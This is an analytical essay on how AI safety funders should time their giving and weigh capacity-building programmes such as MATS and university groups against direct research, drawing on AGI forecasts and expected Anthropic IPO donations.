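In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, William MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss the case for large donors to save most of their money until the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves itself. They think investments could plausibly grow 10- to 100-fold by then. Charities could also expand without hiring people, by using AI workers instead. On this view, money would still be useful after AGI, even if human researchers were not. They think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

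MacAskill suggested in a draft that a large donor might give away 5% of her current budget before the end of 2029. Writing for Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, Carol N (2026) recommends 30–50% in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, partly because future donors already hold shares in AI companies. A donor who gives $1 billion now might supply half of the year's philanthropic funding, but if she waits until it has grown to $10 billion, she might supply only 1%, because the other donors' wealth will have grown too.

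With logarithmic returns, the result depends on the donor's share of the total, so this objection is strong if the other donors give to the same causes. Dickens's earlier models gave similar results. In *Giving now vs. later for existential risk* (Dickens 2020), giving later looked better when nobody else was spending money on the problem, but more spending by others favoured giving now. However, Manifund has an interest in early giving because it distributes grants, and the post suggests giving its own programme $100 million.

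MacAskill and Carol N disagree less about training. MacAskill agrees that donors should spend now on things that will let them give more effectively during the explosion, and thinks such spending often looks best. Carol N replies that ordinary giving already does much to prepare donors, because organisations need time to find out what works and to earn trust. MacAskill also worries that his argument could fail if large-scale giving depends on practical experience that AI can't speed up. In that case, a foundation that plans to give away billions within a few months will have to start training grantmakers and policy staff years before the explosion begins.

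## What have funders and training programmes done?

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, still spends heavily on training. Its capacity-building team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. The team pays for MATS, BlueDot Impact, 80,000 Hours, university groups, conferences and shared offices, among other things. It has 11 staff, a third of Coefficient Giving's AI grantmakers.

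*The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by Asya Bergal of that team, argues that the field should do much more of it. When Bergal joined in 2021, she split her time between technical research grants and capacity building. She later moved to capacity building full time, partly because she thought it did several times as much good, perhaps ten times. She now rates technical grants much more highly than she did in 2021, but she still thinks people badly underrate capacity building.

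She compares spending a little time on direct work with spending it getting an equally talented friend to do direct work for life. The advantage of recruiting the friend shrinks as the deadline gets closer. Suppose recruiting and training her takes a full year, during which neither does any direct work. If the deadline is 40 years away, the two of them do 78 years of work, instead of the 40 the recruiter would do alone. If it is three years away, they do four years instead of three, and if it is two years away, they gain nothing. But if the recruiter spends only a month on it and someone else trains the friend for a year, the two do more work than the recruiter would alone as long as the deadline is more than about 13 months away.

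80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports that BlueDot Impact, with only seven staff, has reached over 7,000 people, almost 1,000 of whom now work full time in AI safety. If, for illustration, its courses made each of those 1,000 people 10% more likely to enter the field, its staff would be responsible for about 100 careers. The 1,000 is hard to reconcile with a field of about 1,100 people unless almost all of them took a BlueDot course, so BlueDot probably counts jobs more broadly.

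Coefficient Giving's budget allows another check. At the earlier estimates of $98,000 to $650,000 per additional researcher, $150 million would add between 230 and 1,500 people. From 2022 to 2025 the field grew by only about 230 people a year. That suggests the true cost is near the top of the range, where training fails the test against direct work even at a hazard rate of 0.2. This check is rough because people reached by the 2025 grants may not have jobs yet, and the team also pays for offices and events that help people who already work in the field.

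### Who agrees with Bergal?

Bergal says she has no rigorous way to compare capacity building with direct work. She still thinks that many of the people now joining organisations such as METR, Redwood Research and Anthropic's safety teams could found or help lead a capacity-building organisation, and would do more good there. She asked several people outside her team for their opinions.

Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, told Bergal that the field is somewhat better off every year because of capacity building from that year or the one before. If he is right, much of the benefit comes soon enough to matter even on a short timeline. He also said that MATS had proved at least competitive with Redwood's own approach to producing more safety research, and that anyone who had advised against working on MATS early on had been wrong. But he didn't know how her team currently divides its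 money. When she put her claim about new hires to him, he said he didn't know how many of them could do the job, but that those who could should strongly consider it.

Ryan Greenblatt agreed that the field does too little capacity building. He put more emphasis on researchers doing it themselves, alongside their research, and thought they should spend more of their time on it. That would ease the shortage of mentors but leave researchers less time for research now.

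Bergal is defending her own programme, and she chose whom to ask. Two of the others she quotes work at Coefficient Giving. Redwood depends on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). But Redwood's leaders didn't play down the value of training, though they had some reason to, because Redwood competes with training programmes for that money. 80,000 Hours also recommends capacity building as one of the most important careers in AI safety, but it receives money from Bergal's team, and she commented on a draft of its guide.

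Bergal makes a concession to short timelines only for high-school programmes. She still considers university groups extremely neglected relative to what they have achieved. Whether the concession should extend to these groups depends on how long students take to become useful. With a four-year lag, a student's expected output is 2.2 researcher-years at h = 0.2 but only 0.27 at h = 0.5. A funder who believes the higher rate should support groups mainly for students who leave university early, as one Redwood researcher did after a MATS fellowship at Redwood.

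### How MATS plans for an unknown date

MATS began as a pilot with five participants, who spent six weeks in a part-time online reading group and then two months on research projects. One participant, Ryan Kidd, sent the organisers suggestions for improving the programme, and they invited him to help run the next one. By 2026, MATS had more than 500 alumni.

Kidd told the podcast Into AI Safety that Coefficient Giving increased its funding as it came to trust the way MATS chooses mentors. MATS had set up a selection committee of the experts Coefficient Giving would have consulted. Coefficient Giving now lets MATS choose the mentors, so its grants in effect fund the research those mentors want to do. Other funders look for good projects that Coefficient Giving has missed, but Kidd says they struggle to find any.

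On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution in January 2026, Kidd compared MATS to an index fund. MATS supports many ideas about how to reduce the risk from AI because it isn't confident enough in any single prediction to rely on it. Kidd takes his dates from forecasting platforms rather than his own judgement, and used a median of 2033 for AGI, with a 20% chance by 2028. He gives extra weight to the years before 2033 because he thinks AGI would be more dangerous if it arrived early, leaving less time for research and legislation.

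He also supports some research that would take humans decades. He argues that AI systems may one day do decades of technical work in a short time, and that they will do it more easily if people have already worked out part of the problem. This is a reason to train some people for ambitious projects even if they will never finish them. It would apply to few trainees, though, because weak early work on a problem does little to help an AI system.

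### Should university groups favour older students?

Early in 2025, an attendee of a workshop for organisers of university AI safety groups wrote up advice on responding to short timelines. The reasoning was that human safety researchers will be largely obsolete once AI can do 99% of the jobs that people now do entirely remotely. The advice was therefore to prioritise graduate students and skilled researchers who could make a real difference within two to three years, and to run selective courses and small gatherings instead of large events. It also said that technically skilled students who need more than three years should consider governance, which has less existing work to learn.

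Organisers who do useful research were also advised not to give it up to run a group, because the most valuable careers to come out of these groups had often been the organisers' own.

The write-up used a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo that gave the milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2028. A first-year student due to graduate in spring 2028 therefore had about an even chance of graduating before it arrived. Those odds would count against her if someone were choosing between two similar students, but they aren't a reason to ignore her. The milestone has not arrived in the nearly two years since, a period in which Kokotajlo had given it a 38% chance of arriving. On his forecast, that alone raises her chance to about 80%, though news of faster progress since then has lowered it again.

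The advice did allow for timelines being longer than expected. It included keeping written records and preparing successors, because finding a new leader is much easier than reviving a group that has shut down. This takes little effort, so it makes sense even for someone who thinks long timelines unlikely.

One reader objected that the advice overrated graduate students. The reader said that people with little experience in AI safety had often produced some of the field's best work, and that undergraduates would often look more promising to anyone who wanted results within two years. The author found this encouraging, since undergraduates are easier to involve.

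Neither side gave any data. The objection is plausible because a graduate student may have a thesis to finish on another subject, while an undergraduate can take a semester off. But Kidd observed that fellows with research experience do better, which favours graduate students. A group could avoid the problem by asking each applicant what she has already built or written and how soon she could work full time, instead of which degree she is taking.

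### Will money soon be easier to find than people?

Many people in AI safety expect large donations from Anthropic's staff. Jeff Kaufman argued in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025) that other donors should therefore give sooner. He normally gives away half his income, and he considered drawing on his savings as well because he expected money to do less good once these new donors arrived. If returns are logarithmic, a dollar given in a year when others give $200 million does five times as much good as one given when they give $1 billion.

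A reader of Bergal's essay used the same expectation to argue for training. Once money is plentiful, the reader argued, the field will be short of good people and projects to spend it on, and capacity building produces both. Training programmes take time to set up and show results, and some grow by building on earlier cohorts, so the reader thought funders should start them before the money comes.

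A large increase in donations could give existing researchers all the money they can use, and would also fund trainees' salaries. Training is most worthwhile relative to direct work when existing researchers have no use for more money. Mentors' time would then be the scarce resource, but a fellowship may need only a little of it.

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes what the company and its people have promised. The table recalculates the sums at $83 a share.

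| Source | Value at $83 a share | When the money could move |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | No timetable yet |
| Shares pledged by employees | About $20 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match for those pledges | About $46 billion | Depends on the pledges |
| Co-founders' promise of 80% of their shares | $112 billion | Some from spring 2027, all by November 2027 |

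TechCrunch estimated the figures for employees. About half of the staff take part, and Anthropic adds three shares for each share pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each share pledged by newer employees. The co-founders can withdraw their pledges and haven't decided who will receive the money. All the values in the table also depend on the share price, which had fallen below $83 within a week, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*.

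Far less money has been committed to specific causes. Anthropic has promised $50 million to charities in the San Francisco area, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank and other local causes. It has committed $200 million to work on AI's effects on jobs, and has given $40 million to a political group that campaigns for AI safeguards. It also pledged $150 million to Claude Corps, a fellowship that sends people early in their careers to help charities use AI. The fellowship doesn't train safety researchers, though the pledge is about as large as the total Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave away in 2025.

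If 5% of the employees' pledges and the company's match went to AI safety over ten years, it would pay for about 1,100 people, assuming each costs $300,000 a year including overheads. That would double the number of people in the field. At 15%, the money would pay for about 3,300.

### What could go wrong with the argument?

The money may not come, or may come slowly. Anthropic employees can put their shares into donor-advised funds, which are charitable giving accounts with no deadline for paying the money out. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported in March 2026 that very rich people often give little at first because they are busy. Employees have more reason to hurry if they expect superintelligence soon. According to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander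 Berger, said in July that his organisation might grow a lot and wanted to spend faster.

On the shortest timelines, the founders could be too late even if they give promptly. They may have to wait until November 2027 to give away most of their shares, and if Lifland and colleagues are right, Top-Expert-Dominating AI may well arrive before that year ends.

Some organisations have rules against taking this money. METR accepts no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk, and told Transformer that in practice it has been stricter than that. Critics also expect donors from the industry to avoid groups that want to stop AI development. The new wealth may therefore do little to fund jobs for trainees who want to test Anthropic's models independently or campaign for a pause.

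A larger problem is that most of these funds depend on the success of AI companies. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted reported an AI-generated estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that established funders such as Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder behind Coefficient Giving, also have much of their wealth tied to AI. Another comment on his question was that money would matter much less after a crash, because dangerous AI would probably be further away.

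That is reassuring for urgent projects but not for training. Trainees can contribute most if AI slows down, because they would have long careers ahead, but a crash in AI shares would leave them with fewer employers. Something similar happened in 2022, when FTX's collapse ended a period of easy funding. Kidd told Into AI Safety that MATS, which had taken no FTX money, was one of the few projects from that summer to survive. A funder who trains people in case advanced AI arrives late should keep some money outside AI shares to employ them.

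The field already trains many junior researchers. Kairos, which supports university groups, and Constellation, which runs a shared office for safety organisations, estimate that about 2,000 people will complete research fellowships in AI safety in 2026, compared with about 300 in fellowships for other kinds of work. If 18–50% of the research fellows became additional researchers, as in the earlier estimates for MATS, the field would gain 370 to 1,000 people in one year. The real number is probably lower, since some people do several fellowships and many programmes are less selective than MATS. But even 370 would be about a third of the present field.

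The new money would therefore do more to increase demand for people who can run things. Leaders of safety organisations told 80,000 Hours that they find it very hard to hire people to run training programmes. IAPS, a policy institute, received thousands of applications for one round of its three-month fellowship, but when it advertised a job helping to run the fellowship, only a few qualified people applied. Most participants in a Kairos fellowship for organisers of university groups have gone into research instead.

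Some programmes have begun to respond. The Generator Residency gives people three months to launch a new project. A reply to Bergal's essay reported that capacity builders are putting more effort into finding policy researchers, managers, recruiters and communicators. Another reader proposed insurance for people who leave secure jobs to start new projects. A funder would pay founders $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years if their project failed and they couldn't find decent work. The reader expected few people to need the payments for long.

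More money could also attract experienced people who need little training. The AI companies are already moving such people into safety work. Head Topics' *Anthropic and OpenAI Redirect Resources to AI Safety Amid Revenue Losses* reports that Amodei said a substantial fraction of Anthropic's technical staff was making this move. OpenAI has also moved 5–10% of its computing from training new models to safety work. Charities can't match the companies' pay today, but with billions of dollars they could come closer.

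### Do these choices match the forecasts?

No major funder appears to have announced cuts to training because of short timelines. Most changes are to whom programmes try to reach and how long they keep participants.

| Organisation or adviser | What it did or recommended | Forecast or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Kept funding courses, fellowships and student groups, and wants more people to start programmes | Bergal gives no date, but says many people become useful within a year |
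| MATS | Grew, lengthened its extension and added a residency of up to two years | Median for AGI of 2033, with 20% by 2028 |
| Adviser to university groups | Favour people who can contribute within two to three years, but keep the groups alive | Even odds of the milestone before 2028 |
| MIRI | Moved most of its effort from research to policy and communications | Median for AGI nine years away in 2023, and little hope that research would succeed in time |
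| Anthropic and OpenAI | Moved existing staff to safety work | Recent incidents and the pace of AI development |

These decisions are less independent than they look, because Coefficient Giving funds MATS, 80,000 Hours and Redwood and advises other donors on where to give. When all four favour training, their agreement is closer to one judgement than to four separate ones. Transformer, which also gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, reported that the funder has acknowledged its outsized role and asked other funders to correct its blind spots.

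Forecasts explain only part of the difference between the organisations. MIRI's median forecast in 2023 was later than the forecast behind the university advice, yet MIRI made the larger change. Its leaders doubted that more research would solve the problem, so they saw less value in researchers having extra years to work. A funder who shares that doubt should fund fewer research fellowships, even if she expects superintelligence to arrive late.

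MATS is the clearest test of whether a programme's choices match its forecast, because Kidd gave dates and the programme has become longer. On his January figures, a second year of training before any useful work would reduce a fellow's expected output by about 9%, assuming that the yearly risk after 2033 stays at its level just before then, so the extra year is worthwhile if it makes her at least 1.1 times as productive. Under the November forecast by Lifland and colleagues, it would have to make her between 1.5 and 2.9 times as productive.

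MATS's longer programmes therefore fit the forecast Kidd was using but would be hard to justify as preparation under the November forecast. The two-year residency is easier to justify than it looks from these figures, because it is for people who already have a research agenda. If they do useful research from the first month, most of the residency is direct work, and the deadline reduces its value much less than it would reduce the value of two years of classes.
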